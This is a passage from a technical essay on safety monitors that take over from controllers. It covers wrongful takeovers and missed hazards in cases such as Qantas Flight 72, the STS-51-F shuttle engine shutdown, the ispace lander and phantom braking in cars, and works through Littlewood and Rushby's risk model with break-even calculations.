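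Each display depended on its own attitude computer, which marked its data as invalid when it detected a failure. The display then needed about 40 seconds to reset. The second letter, the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* of February 2003, notes that the manufacturer, Rockwell Collins, specified these computers to work at rotation rates up to 128° per second. The displays failed well before the aircraft reached that rate.

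On the test bench, the first officer's computer gave erratic readings even when still, so its invalid flag was correct. The captain's computer passed the standard tests, which rolled it at only 10° per second. When investigators tried higher rates, it flagged its data as invalid at about 40° per second, less than a third of the specified limit. Rockwell Collins could not explain this. The company had not required tests at high rates because it considered the low-rate results enough to infer the results at high rates.

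The letter does not establish whether the captain's computer was still producing good data when it raised the flag. If it was, the flag was a false alarm. If it wasn't, the flag was correct and the fault was in the measurement. In either case the unit did not meet its specification, and a test at the specified rates would have exposed the fault before the flight. The A300's display computers, by contrast, had met their specification.

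### A correct altimeter and a wrong estimate

The Japanese company ispace lost a lunar lander in April 2023 because its software rejected a sensor that was working. During the descent, the software compared the altimeter's measurements with its own estimate of the lander's altitude. If the two differed by too much, it treated the altimeter as faulty and stopped using its measurements. ispace had included this filter to keep the lander stable if the altimeter failed.

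On the way to its landing site, the lander crossed the rim of a crater, where the ground dropped by about 3 km. The measured altitude rose sharply, as it should have. Moon Monday, a newsletter on lunar exploration, reports that the increase matched the crater's depth. The filter nevertheless rejected the measurement, and the software ignored the altimeter from then on.

According to ispace (2023), the lander completed its planned braking and slowed to less than 1 m/s. Its estimated altitude was zero, but it was actually about 5 km above the surface. It kept descending slowly until it ran out of fuel, then probably fell. Descending the remaining 5 km at 1 m/s would have taken more than 80 minutes. A fall from that height in lunar gravity ends at over 400 km/h.

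A large difference between an estimate and a measurement shows that at least one of them is wrong or that the ground has changed, but not which. The filter always attributed the difference to an altimeter fault. After that, nothing could correct the estimate, and later measurements would have kept differing from it. The fallback was the estimate alone, which was less reliable than the altimeter it replaced.

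Raising the filter's limit above 3 km would have let through the true measurement, but also an altimeter error of almost 3 km, which is enough to destroy a lander. As with Flight 903, the designers needed another kind of evidence more than they needed a new limit.

They had also chosen the original limit for different terrain. ispace moved the landing site after the critical design review of February 2021, and its later simulations did not adequately represent the ground along the new route. Nobody changed the filter, so it kept a limit that was sensible over a plain but unsafe at a cliff.

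### Failed thermometers on a healthy engine

In the remaining two accidents, the readings were false. The Space Shuttle's main engines ran so hot that a failing turbopump could destroy one within moments, so a monitor shut an engine down if the pump's temperature crossed a limit, called a redline. On 29 July 1985, this monitor shut down one of Challenger's three engines during the climb to orbit on mission STS-51-F.

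NASA's *STS 51-F National Space Transportation System Mission Report* (1985) describes how engine 1 came to shut down. Two sensors measured the temperature of the gas leaving the engine's fuel turbopump. Two minutes after lift-off, the first showed signs of failing and began to drift. The second apparently failed at 221 seconds. At 343 seconds the first sensor's drifting reading crossed the redline, and the engine shut down. Every other measurement on that engine was satisfactory.

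Then a sensor on engine 3 also began to drift upwards, and it crossed its redline at about 493 seconds. The other sensor on that pump still read normally. NASA had the crew disable the automatic shutdown for the two remaining engines, because another wrongful shutdown seemed more dangerous than flying without protection against a real overheating pump. Challenger flew that way for about a minute and a half, until the engines cut off at 582 seconds.

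Challenger reached a lower orbit than planned, in the programme's first "abort to orbit". The crew had burned over 4,000 pounds of manoeuvring propellant on the way up, and used more to raise the orbit afterwards. One experiment got only four of the eight engine burns it needed in orbit. Even so, NASA extended the mission by a day, and its mission summary, *STS-51F*, records the flight as a success.

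According to the Los Angeles Times' *Longstanding Problem Caused Engine Shutdown Last Month*, each engine had four temperature sensors and shut down only if two of them signalled overheating. This rule should have protected the engine from a single sensor failure. Three sensors had failed on earlier launches, but never two at once. However, the failures were not independent, because every sensor contained a very thin platinum wire that became brittle from the heat of a manufacturing step, at about 1,970°F.

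The engineers had known about the fault for almost two years. Rocketdyne, which built the engines, began to investigate in November 1983 and developed a sensor made at a lower temperature. The new sensors were due to first fly on the next launch, in August 1985.

The monitor also disregarded unreasonably high readings, since these suggested a broken sensor. But this "reasonableness limit" was 2,900 degrees on the Rankine scale, or about 2,440°F, while an engine could run safely only up to about 1,300°F. A reading between these two values was high enough to signal danger but not high enough to be disregarded. A wire that snaps cleanly may send the reading straight past this range, but the reading from a sensor that fails slowly drifts through it and looks exactly like that of an overheating engine. On engine 3, the faulty reading exceeded the reasonableness limit three seconds after it had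 crossed the redline.

The same mission had an earlier shutdown, on 12 July, when a coolant valve on engine 2 moved too slowly as the engines started. All three engines stopped three seconds before the planned lift-off. That time the valve really had a fault, and stopping only delayed the launch by 17 days because the shuttle was still on the launch pad.

### A false angle that got past the sensor check

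On 7 October 2008, the flight control computers on Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330, suddenly pitched the nose down while the aircraft was cruising over the Indian Ocean. The command was meant to protect the aircraft from a stall, but the aircraft was not stalling.

These computers continually check the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If it becomes too large, the wing stalls, so the computers override the pilot and push the nose down. This is a safety monitor with a simple fallback. It depends on readings of the angle, and three units on the A330 each provide one.

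ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report of the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, traces the error to one of the three units. It began to send brief false values, or spikes, and marked them as valid. The flight computers had a procedure for such cases:

1. Normally, they used the average of the angles from units 1 and 2.
2. If either value differed too much from the middle value of all three, they ignored the new data and kept using the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
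3. If the difference lasted for more than one second, they rejected that unit for the rest of the flight.
4. After 1.2 seconds they took the current average of units 1 and 2 once, without comparing it with unit 3, and then returned to normal.

A single short spike did no harm because it ended before step 4, and a lasting error did no harm because step 3 removed the unit. But on Flight 72, one spike ended within one second and another was present exactly 1.2 seconds after the first began, and the computers accepted it. The true angle was 2.3° and the spike was 50.6°, so the average was about 26°.

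Two protective functions responded. One commanded 4° of nose-down elevator and the other 6°, and the computers added the two commands. The captain pulled back on his sidestick at once, but this had no effect for about 1.8 seconds. The drop threw almost everyone who was not strapped in against the ceiling. At least 110 passengers and nine of the 12 crew suffered injuries, 12 of them serious. A second, weaker dive followed less than three minutes later.

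If the computers had used the middle of the three values, the answer would have been close to 2.3° and the spike would have been harmless. Airbus avoided this method because sensors 2 and 3 are close together on the right side of the fuselage, and both can be wrong in the same way when the aircraft flies slightly sideways. The middle value would then come from one of the wrong sensors, not the correct one on the left. Airbus's design protected the aircraft from that error but left it vulnerable to false readings like this spike, which are much rarer.

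The ATSB found no other such case in over 28 million flight hours of the A330 and its sister aircraft, the A340. The same kind of unit produced spikes on two other known flights, but neither led to a dive. Airbus redesigned the procedure even though this record satisfied the certification rules, which allow an occasional failure if it is "hazardous" but not "catastrophic".

On the Qantas flight, the first of two monitors checked the sensors and missed a hazard by letting the spike through. The second then wrongly took over because of data the first had approved. The ispace lander's filter made the opposite mistake to the first monitor and rejected a good sensor. Making a sensor check stricter to prevent an accident like the Qantas one therefore makes an accident like the ispace one more likely.

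### Two computers that are both right

A monitor can also raise a false alarm when no sensor has failed and every program is correct. Each of the A330's primary flight computers contains a command channel, which calculates how to move the control surfaces, and a monitor channel, which repeats the calculation. If the two results differ by more than a threshold for longer than a set time, the computer loses some or all of its functions and another computer takes over.

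The clocks of the two channels are not synchronised, so the channels read the sensors at slightly different moments. The ATSB says this makes the monitoring more robust, but it also means the channels never have quite the same data. If an elevator is moving at 20° per second, two readings taken 0.04 seconds apart differ by 0.8°. A monitor with a threshold of half a degree and no waiting time would report a failure, although both readings were accurate when taken.

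The gap can become larger when a program has to make a yes-or-no decision. On the A330, the stall protection acts immediately when the aircraft is more than 500 feet above the ground, but waits for two seconds when it is lower. Suppose that an aircraft is descending through 500 feet as the angle of attack passes its limit. One channel reads 501 feet and commands the nose down, while the other reads 499 feet and waits. The height differs by only two feet, but the commands are completely different. (This is an illustration and not a recorded event.)

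Flight 72's spikes could have had a similar effect on the comparison. If one channel took its unchecked sample during a spike and the other just after it, the first would use an angle of 26° and the second 2.3°. The computers also limit how fast the value they use can change, so the wrong value would fall back gradually and the disagreement could outlast the spike. The crew received fault messages of the kind these comparisons produce, but the messages alone do not prove that sampling times were responsible.

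### Cars that brake for nothing

In automatic emergency braking, the driver is the monitored controller. As with Auto GCAS, the fallback can do only one thing well, which in a car is to brake. Nearly every cause in the table can produce false activations, which drivers call "phantom braking".

The sensor can mislead the system. For example, radar may pick up a strong echo from a steel plate in the road or a sign above it, but be unable to measure the object's height well enough to rule out a stopped car. The monitored property can also be a poor sign of danger. For example, a system that assumes its own car will keep going straight may brake for a car parked beside a bend.

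The threshold poses a problem that better sensors do not solve, because a driver can often still avoid an obstacle by swerving when it is too late to brake. A car travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) that can brake at 8 m/s² needs 25²/16, or about 39 m, to stop. To steer around the obstacle, it has to move perhaps 2 m sideways, which takes about 0.9 seconds at a sideways acceleration of 5 m/s². The car travels 22 m in that time. Between 39 m and 22 m from the obstacle, the same position and speed may belong to a car whose alert driver is about to change lanes or one whose distracted driver is about to crash.

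If the system brakes at 39 m, it prevents the collision but sometimes overrides a driver who had the situation under control. If it waits until 22 m, it almost never interrupts a sound driver, but hits the obstacle at about 16 m/s when the driver is not paying attention. This conflict disappears at low speed. With the same figures, a car at 8 m/s can stop in 4 m but needs 7 m to swerve, so the system can wait until the driver can no longer steer around the obstacle and still stop in time. The stopping and swerving distances are equal at about 14 m/s, or 52 km/h.

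Finally, the fault can be in the braking system's own software. In October 2021, Tesla recalled nearly 12,000 cars after an update to its driver-assistance software. According to the recall notice, a communication failure between two chips in the car's computer could produce wrong estimates of other vehicles' speeds, which could trigger false warnings and unnecessary braking.

Hard braking meant to prevent an accident can cause one if the driver behind has no warning. In 2025 Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, recalled its driving software over unexpected hard braking. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had begun to investigate after motorcyclists ran into the backs of two Zoox vehicles.

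NHTSA's 2024 standard for emergency braking in new cars includes two tests for false activation. The car drives at 80 km/h over a steel plate like those used to cover trenches during roadworks in one test, and between two parked cars in the other. The system fails if it adds more than 0.25 g of braking. Other tests in the standard require the car to avoid collisions, so a manufacturer cannot pass by making the system inactive. However, requiring the car to avoid collisions completely at higher speeds also encourages earlier braking, when a driver could still have steered around the obstacle.

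These tests cover two well-known sources of confusion, but they cannot measure how often a system brakes falsely on ordinary roads. Suppose a system brakes falsely once every 50,000 km and each car is driven 15,000 km a year. A typical owner might experience a false activation once every three or four years, while a million such cars would produce 300,000 a year. A test track would be very unlikely to reveal the problem, because the trigger would probably be a scene nobody had thought to build there.

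### What better code would change

If every monitor in these cases had matched its specification, Tesla's cars would not have braked because of a broken link between two chips, and the captain of the Comair flight might have kept his attitude display. Formal proof, generated code and thorough testing are all good at removing faults of this kind, including those that caused false reports in the self-checks that Leveson and colleagues' students wrote.

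The other accidents would have happened anyway. The A300's display computers would still have reset at 40° per second, and the shuttle's monitor would still have acted on a drifting thermometer. Different teams wrote the software for the A330's command and monitor channels, which protects against one team's programming mistakes. But both teams worked from the same specification, and the 1.2-second gap was in the design. ispace said its software "did not perform as expected", but by its own account the filter rejected a measurement far from the estimate, as it was designed to do. The disagreement between unsynchronised channels doesn't come from a mistake in either program, so correcting each program separately would not remove it.

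Some of the remedies were still changes to software. Airbus rewrote the A330's procedure, and the NTSB asked for new software on the A300. But in both cases, someone first had to notice that the requirement was wrong.

Littlewood and Rushby therefore separate the question of whether the monitor is perfect, meaning that it never misjudges the property it checks, from the question of how well that property represents the real event. They argue that the property can't represent the event perfectly, because it is only a model of the outside world and works better in some situations than in others. Its reliability has to be measured with those situations taken into account. For example, a roll rate above 40° per second may be an excellent sign of corrupt data in level flight but a very poor one in a stalled aircraft that is rolling from side to side.

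## When does adding a monitor lower the total risk?

Suppose a controller makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours of operation. Its monitor catches 99% of these errors, but also takes over wrongly once in 100 hours. In 10,000 hours there will be, on average, 0.99 right takeovers and 100 wrongful ones. The share of takeovers that are justified is therefore

0.99 / (0.99 + 100) ≈ 1%.

The monitor catches 99% of the dangerous errors, yet about 99% of its takeovers are wrongful because the base rate, the frequency of dangerous errors, is so low. Catching every error would leave the share of takeovers that are justified at about 1%. Reducing wrongful takeovers to one in 10,000 hours would raise that share to about half. Improving the controller lowers the share. If the controller errs only once in 100,000 hours, about one takeover in a thousand is justified.

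The monitor can still be worth adding when this share is low. In this example, it prevents about one accident for every hundred wrongful takeovers, so it lowers the total harm only if a wrongful takeover does less than about a hundredth of the harm of an accident. A wrongful takeover that delays a parcel by a minute meets that condition, but one that causes hard braking in heavy traffic may not.

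This calculation treats all three rates as known. In a system safe enough to put into service, some of them are usually too low to measure by testing. Littlewood and Rushby therefore built a model that also draws on other evidence, such as formal proofs.

### Why engineers can't multiply two failure probabilities

The model grew out of work on Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, in the early 1990s. Two systems there can each shut down the reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody thought it plausible to claim that the code was free of faults. Instead, the system was allowed to fail at most once in every 1,000 times the reactor needed to shut down. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler.

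If the secondary system also failed once in 1,000 demands, and the two systems failed independently, both would fail together once in a million demands. Knight and Leveson did not find such independence even in separately written programs. One explanation is that some demands are harder than others.

For example, suppose 1% of demands are hard. Each system fails on one in ten of the hard demands and on none of the easy ones, so each fails once in 1,000 demands overall. Both fail on one in a hundred of the hard demands, which is one in 10,000 of all demands. That is a hundred times the rate obtained by multiplying their overall failure rates.

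In general, the probability that both systems fail is

p_A·p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B),

where p_A and p_B are their overall failure probabilities, and θ_A and θ_B are their probabilities of failing on a particular demand. The covariance is positive if the two systems tend to have trouble with the same demands. In the example it contributes 99% of the total. Rushby, in *On the reliability of Monitored Systems*, a set of slides about the model, calls it infeasible to measure how strongly the failures depend on each other.

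### Using the probability that the monitor is imperfect

Littlewood and Rushby avoid the covariance by asking how probable it is that the simpler system can fail at all, rather than how often it fails. They call a system "perfect" if it will never have a critical failure, however long it is in use. This claim isn't plausible for a system of 100,000 lines of code, but it might be plausible for a very simple one.

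The argument has three steps, with A as the complex system and B as the simple one:

1. The two systems can fail together only if A fails and B is imperfect.
2. To be cautious, assume that an imperfect B fails every time A does.
3. Whether B contains a fault somewhere has no bearing on whether A fails on this particular demand. The probability of both is therefore the product p_A·p_B, where p_B is now the probability that B is imperfect.

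Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, illustrate a close variant of this argument with two urns. The first urn contains all possible demands, and the black balls are the demands on which A fails. The second contains all the programs that a comparable team might have written for B, and the black balls are the flawed ones. Developing B is a draw from the second urn, and each demand is a draw from the first. The colour of one ball doesn't affect the colour of the other. The failures of two ordinary systems are linked because both outcomes depend on the same ball from the first urn.

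The multiplication is valid when p_A and p_B are known, but in practice assessors have to estimate them, and the estimates may be linked. An assessor who sees A fail in a test may suspect that the developers misunderstood the requirements, and lose confidence in B as well. Littlewood and Rushby assign a separate probability C to all such shared doubts, and assume that both systems fail if any of them is justified. The bound becomes roughly C + P_A·P_B, where C, P_A and P_B are the assessors' estimates.

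With C = 10⁻⁵, P_A = 10⁻³ and P_B = 10⁻², the result is 2 × 10⁻⁵, or one failure in 50,000 demands. Half of this comes from the shared doubts (C), so even a flawless B would only halve the figure. British assessors commonly refuse to accept claimed failure probabilities below about 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ for any single system, however good the evidence, and the value of C is based on this custom.

A later method by Littlewood and Povyakalo does not need C. It says to "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If assessors are 95% confident that P_A is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that P_B is too, they can be 85% confident that the two systems fail together less than once in 100 million demands.

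### The risk of a monitored system

A safety monitor differs from the secondary system at Sizewell in two ways. The controller is at work all the time, so its failures have a rate per hour and not a probability per demand. And only the monitor can cause a wrongful takeover. Littlewood and Rushby adapt the model accordingly and arrive at this bound on the risk per hour:

risk ≤ c₁(M₁ + F_A·P_B1) + c₂(M₂ + F_B2·P_B2).

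| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| c₁ | Cost of a missed hazard |
| c₂ | Cost of a wrongful takeover |
| F_A | Rate at which the controller breaks a safety requirement |
| P_B1 | Probability that the monitor is imperfect in a way that could make it miss a hazard |
| P_B2 | Probability that the monitor is imperfect in a way that could cause a wrongful takeover |
| F_B2 | Rate of wrongful takeovers if the monitor is imperfect in that way |
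| M₁, M₂ | Rates of missed hazards and wrongful takeovers caused by parts that the controller and monitor share, such as a sensor |

The costs represent the worst case and have to be on the same scale, usually money, which can include damage to a company's reputation.

A flaw that could make the monitor miss hazards matters only when the controller creates a hazard, so the formula multiplies P_B1 by the small number F_A. A flaw that could cause wrongful takeovers can do harm even if the controller never makes a mistake. Littlewood and Rushby therefore consider a modest value such as 10⁻³ enough for P_B1, but ask for something like 10⁻⁶ for P_B2 unless wrongful takeovers do little harm or tests have shown that F_B2 is low.

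### The break-even point

Littlewood and Rushby do not calculate when a monitor is worth having, but the answer follows from their formula. Without a monitor, every dangerous failure of the controller does its full harm, and the risk is c₁(M₁ + F_A). Treating the bound for the monitored system as an equality and setting the two risks equal gives

c₂/c₁ = F_A(1 − P_B1) / (M₂ + F_B2·P_B2).

The numerator is the rate of accidents that the monitor prevents, and the denominator is the rate of wrongful takeovers. M₁ drops out because the monitor has no effect on the hazards it misses through shared parts. The ratio c₂/c₁ is the most harm a wrongful takeover can do, relative to a missed hazard, before the monitor raises the total risk.

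For example, if P_B1, P_B2 and F_B2 are all 10⁻³ and M₂ is 10⁻⁷, with the rates per hour, the monitor causes a wrongful takeover about once in 900,000 hours.

| Controller's dangerous failures per hour | Break-even value of c₂/c₁ |
|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | about 9 |
| 10⁻⁶ | about 0.9 |
| 10⁻⁷ | about 0.09 |

With the worst of these controllers, the monitor is worth having even if a wrongful takeover is several times as harmful as a missed hazard, but with the best, it is worth having only if a wrongful takeover does at most about an eleventh as much harm as a missed hazard. As a controller improves, the monitor can prevent less harm, while wrongful takeovers remain as frequent. A monitor that clearly reduced the total risk when a product was launched could therefore increase it after several years of improvements to the controller.

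The break-even value is conservative because the figure for the monitored risk is an upper bound. The monitor lowers the risk at values below break-even, provided the estimates are right, and might still lower it at values above.

The designer can also use the formula to decide what to improve. Reducing P_B1 from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶ would change the break-even value by only 0.1%. Reducing P_B2 by the same factor would raise it elevenfold, and nearly all the remaining wrongful takeovers would then come from shared parts. Raising it further would require giving the monitor its own sensors.

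### What a false alarm costs

On 8 February 2005, an Airbus A340 was flying from Hong Kong to London when two of its four engines lost power. Their tanks were empty and the other two engines' tanks were very low, although there was plenty of fuel elsewhere on board. The crew declared an emergency and landed in Amsterdam.

As Littlewood and Rushby recount, two computers moved fuel between the tanks, and the "healthiest" one was in command. Both had known faults. The one in command was calculating the right instructions, but one of its faults kept them from reaching the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel levels and could warn of low fuel, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored it unless both fuel computers had failed.

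The investigators did not explain this rule. Littlewood and Rushby suspect it was meant to prevent false alarms, since a working fuel computer has more sensor data than the separate device and can judge the levels better. If so, the designers caused a missed hazard by guarding against an error that would have done very little harm. A false warning would have sent the pilots to their standard checks for fuel problems, so c₂ was small and the designers could have let the monitor raise alarms much more readily.

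They also suggest that the distribution of fuel among the tanks would be a better property to monitor. An uneven distribution would have shown up early in the flight, long before any tank was nearly empty, and checking for it seems unlikely to cause false alarms.

Flight 903, whose displays went blank during a stall, was the opposite case, with a very high c₂. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that a monitor was probably the wrong solution there. They suggest alternatives such as a data bus that tolerates faults, or checksums, which are extra digits that show whether data changed in transit.

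### Are the probabilities more than guesses?

According to Littlewood and Rushby, a one-in-a-thousand chance that a program is imperfect describes all the programs that comparable engineering methods might have produced for the same task. The probability therefore has a clear meaning even though any one finished program either contains a fault or does not. It cannot be measured, however, because nobody will write thousands of versions of one monitor and examine each for faults.

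The values therefore depend on expert judgement. Assessors consider how simple the monitor is, how much of it has a formal proof, and how far they trust the proof tools. Littlewood and Rushby think that estimates between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ are credible, but admit that there is no experience in making them. So two reasonable assessors could reach opposite conclusions about the same monitor. For the controller in the example above, which fails once in a million hours, a P_B2 of 10⁻² gives a break-even value of 0.1, and a P_B2 of 10⁻⁴ gives 5.

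Rushby offers two readings of the record of certified aircraft software and says he does not know which is true. The first is that no aircraft had crashed because of its software, so the most rigorous certification might deliver a probability of imperfection below 10⁻⁹. The second is that several lesser incidents suggest a failure rate of about 10⁻⁷. In that case, certification might deliver a probability of imperfection of only 10⁻⁴, and the rest of the reliability would come from extensive testing that developers do but don't claim credit for. The two estimates of what certification delivers differ by a factor of 100,000.

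More testing may help less than expected. A long run without failures could mean that the program is perfect, or that it has a fault that almost never causes a failure. Zhao and colleagues report that, under the most cautious assumptions, even infinitely many successful tests do not increase confidence that the program is perfect.

They therefore replace perfection with "quasi-perfection", meaning a failure probability below some tiny value ε. For a reactor system that expects 100 demands in its lifetime, an ε of about 10⁻⁴ gives a 99% chance of no failures at all. The probability that both systems fail is then at most

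ε(1 − p_B) + p_A·p_B,

where p_B is the probability that B is not even quasi-perfect. The first term is the price of the weaker claim. In return, test results can raise the assessors' confidence more easily, at least for some combinations of values. Zhao and colleagues prove this for a pair of shutdown systems like those at Sizewell, and a continuously running monitor would need an adapted version.

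The model lists the judgements that a safety case depends on. Anyone who claims that a monitor lowers the risk has to state a value for each symbol, so others can dispute the values one at a time.

### Faults in the specification and the fallback

A second objection is that a formal proof only shows that the monitor meets its specification, which may itself be wrong. Littlewood and Rushby anticipate this by defining perfection as the absence of critical failures, so a monitor that follows a bad specification does not automatically count as perfect. They also recommend taking the monitored properties from the system's safety case, the structured argument that the system is safe enough, rather than from the detailed software requirements. Critical software usually meets those requirements, and the fault is often in the requirements themselves, as it was on the A340.

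This reply only partly solves the problem, because the formula has no term for how well the monitored property matches the real hazard. An assessor who entered only a small P_B2 for the monitor on Flight 903 would have concluded that wrongful takeovers were almost impossible.

The omitted term can outweigh everything else in the formula. Suppose a monitor follows its specification exactly, but its specified safety margin is so wide that the monitor stops a sound controller once in 1,000 hours. Adding this rate to the denominator of the break-even fraction reduces the value for the worst controller in the table from about 9 to 0.01. For monitors that use cautious limits, like the one that assumed a wet road, this term will probably be the largest.

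The model also leaves out the fallback, so a hazard counts as dealt with once the monitor raises the alarm. Littlewood and Rushby list recovery mechanisms as future work. If the fallback fails in a fraction q of the cases where it is needed, the monitor prevents only F_A(1 − P_B1)(1 − q) accidents per hour.

In one of Al-Eryani's simulations of a mobile phone network, an attacker's devices created real extra traffic in one cell, so the monitor's measurements were accurate and it switched to the fallback when it should have. The fallback kept the network within its safe limits when the devices added up to two sessions per time step, but not when they added five.

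### Estimating the rate of wrongful takeovers

Wrongful takeovers are hard to identify because nobody sees what the controller would have done next. One solution is to load the recorded situation into a simulator, leave the controller in command and see what happens.

Replaying a takeover once is not enough, since the outcome may depend on a gust of wind or another driver's reaction. If engineers replay it 1,000 times with slightly different conditions and the controller stays safe in 970 of the runs, they can count the event as 0.97 of a wrongful takeover and add up these fractions over all recorded takeovers. The replay has to give the controller the same faulty sensor readings it had at the time, or the controller will look better than it was. The simulator also has to be realistic, which Jäger and colleagues found hard to achieve with their delivery robot.

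Another solution is to run the monitor without letting it intervene and record when it would have taken over. The engineers can then see what the controller does in those cases. This is safe only if a test driver or another safeguard is ready to step in, and whenever one does, the engineers again can't see what would have happened if the controller had stayed in control.

A test with no wrongful takeovers still puts an upper limit on their rate. Suppose they occur at random at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in n hours is e^(−λn), which falls to 5% when λn = ln 20, or about 3. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, the test would have had more than a 95% chance of producing at least one wrongful takeover. Statisticians therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/n.

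After 3,000 hours without a wrongful takeover, the limit is one in 1,000 hours. The example above used this value for F_B2, so it assumed a feasible amount of testing. Demonstrating the monitor's overall rate of about one in 900,000 hours by testing alone would take about 2.7 million hours, or nearly a year for 1,000 vehicles that each run eight hours a day. The rest of the support for that rate has to come from the judgement about P_B2. If even one wrongful takeover during final testing turns out to come from a fault in the monitor, the developers can no longer claim that the monitor is perfect, and Littlewood and Rushby would have them replace it entirely.

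The 3/n rule also assumes that conditions occur in testing as often as they will in real use. Ordinary flying, for instance, would not have exposed the problem with the check that blanked the displays on Flight 903.

The share of hazards that a monitor catches is even harder to measure. By the same reasoning, engineers would need to see it catch 300 hazards without a miss to establish, with 95% confidence, that it catches at least 99% of them. The controller at the start of this section would take three million hours to produce that many hazards, so engineers have to create most of them by injecting faults or using a simulator.

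A low false-alarm rate per check can also be misleading. A monitor that checks ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If each check has a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm, the monitor will raise one about every 28 hours. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) describes a monitor whose probability of raising any false alarm across all its checks stays below a chosen limit.

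A supermartingale certificate is a counterpart to the Lyapunov function for machines subject to random disturbances. It gives each state a number that should fall on average as the machine moves, and the monitor raises an alarm when the evidence suggests that the number is rising instead. The monitor's guarantee limits the chance of an alarm before the average has begun to rise. But a rising average only means that the certificate no longer proves the machine safe. The controller may still be sound, in which case the takeover would be wrongful even though the alarm was formally correct.

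### Allowing for delay

Littlewood and Rushby's formula does not include time, so it counts a hazard as caught even if the monitor detects it too late. According to Al-Eryani, Kaczmarek's *A neuromorphic safety monitor for verifiable runtime assurance in stochastic control loops* (2026) treats the monitor as an imperfect sensor with a measured miss rate, false-alarm rate, and variation in detection delay. The paper uses these measurements to derive an upper limit on the probability of a failure within a given period.

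A simplified calculation shows why the delay matters. Let m be the share of hazards that the monitor misses, and d the share of its detections that come too late for the fallback. If the fallback otherwise works, the probability that a hazard leads to an accident within T hours is at most

T·F_A·[m + (1 − m)d].

A monitor can be well worth adding and still leave the system too dangerous to use. For the controller from the start of this section, with F_A = 10⁻⁴ and m = 1%, the limit over 100 hours is 0.01% if every detection is in time and about 0.06% if 5% are too late. That is a sixfold increase, but the break-even cost of a wrongful takeover falls by only 5%, because the monitor still prevents 94% of the accidents, down from 99%.

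Al-Eryani points out that a monitor's delay and the prevention of false alarms both use up the same safety margin. Suppose a drone flies towards a boundary at 20 m/s, and the trigger is 10 m before the last point at which the fallback could still turn it round. A delay of 0.3 seconds uses up 6 m of this margin, so the designer can move the trigger at most 4 m closer to the boundary to prevent false alarms from small position errors. With a faster monitor, the designer could move it further.

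Kaczmarek's limit applies to errors that occur at random with a measurable frequency. Al-Eryani objects that an attacker's interference has no such frequency. A monitor that misses 1% of hazards in ordinary operation may miss every hazard an attacker prepares, because the attacker can choose the conditions in which the monitor fails.

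## How can wrongful takeovers be made rarer without missing real hazards?

The easiest way to make a monitor interrupt less often is to move its trigger threshold closer to the danger, but by itself this reduces wrongful takeovers at the expense of missing more hazards. The larger recoverable regions described earlier avoid this problem. Designers have other methods, but each makes the monitor worse at catching some kind of hazard.

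### Acting at the last safe moment

Auto GCAS, the F-16's ground-collision avoidance system, has to work for pilots who deliberately fly fast and low. Hobbs and colleagues report that its developers ranked the requirement to "do no harm" first, "do not interfere" second, and "prevent collisions", the system's purpose, last.

Under the first group of rules, the recovery must not leave the jet uncontrollable, the pilot can interrupt it, and the system must not act if a subsystem it relies on has failed. The system also stays inactive during aerial refuelling, at very high angles of attack, and when the jet is flying too slowly. The second group keeps it inactive during landings and lets the pilot turn it off.

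Each of these exceptions is a gap in coverage. A disoriented pilot on a landing approach gets no help, and one whose jet is already too slow for the recovery gets only a low-speed warning.

The ranking makes sense because pilots can switch the system off. One pilot in a study of responses to the system said that a single false "fly-up" (an automatic pull-up with no collision ahead) would probably make pilots turn it off. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* claims that the system can prevent 98% of fatal F-16 crashes in which the pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. If a more cautious version could prevent 99.5%, but its false alarms led one pilot in twenty to turn it off, it would prevent only 94.5% across the fleet.

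To avoid false alarms, the developers had to define "too early". They used time available, which is how much longer the system could wait before starting the recovery. If the recovery starts when time available is zero, the jet just scrapes the ground.

In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles, and started a hard recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. After each run they rated the timing, their anxiety and how aggressive the manoeuvre was. The developers used the results to set a limit of 1.5 seconds. A recovery that starts with less time available counts as nuisance-free, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up.

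The system therefore has to act within a window of 1.5 seconds. A jet in a steep dive, losing 900 feet per second, falls 1,350 feet in that time. In a shallow 5° dive at 500 knots, it descends only about 110 feet. A 100-foot error in the terrain data hardly matters in the steep dive, but it uses up almost the whole window in the shallow one. Pilots can choose between a "norm" mode, with safety buffers that suit most flying, and a "min" mode for low flying, with smaller buffers and less protection.

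A system with several escape manoeuvres can wait even longer before taking over. Hobbs and colleagues describe a popular approach in which the monitor acts only when the last available manoeuvre is about to become impossible. If a mountain blocks a straight pull-up but the aircraft could still turn away, the monitor leaves the pilot in charge. But if the last manoeuvre goes wrong, there is no alternative left.

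Air Combat Command reports that the flight tests, which ended in autumn 2010, included 103 flights and 1,670 automatic fly-ups with no failures. If the tests resembled real emergencies, the 3/n rule from the previous section puts the failure rate below about one in 550. The result shows that the recovery works once it starts, but not how often the system interrupts pilots who don't need help.

In an undated count, the Air Force Research Laboratory credits Auto GCAS with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. An earlier count by the laboratory gave 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, with the most recent confirmed save in July 2020. Both counts include only correct takeovers, so they can't show how rare wrongful ones are. The system was still being expanded and upgraded in May 2026, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance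 system* (2026).

The F-16's system can wait until the last moment, letting an alert pilot act first, because its automatic 5 g pull is a strong recovery. A car's emergency brake can't do the same at high speed, because by the time the driver can no longer swerve, it is too late to stop.

### Planning with the monitor's data

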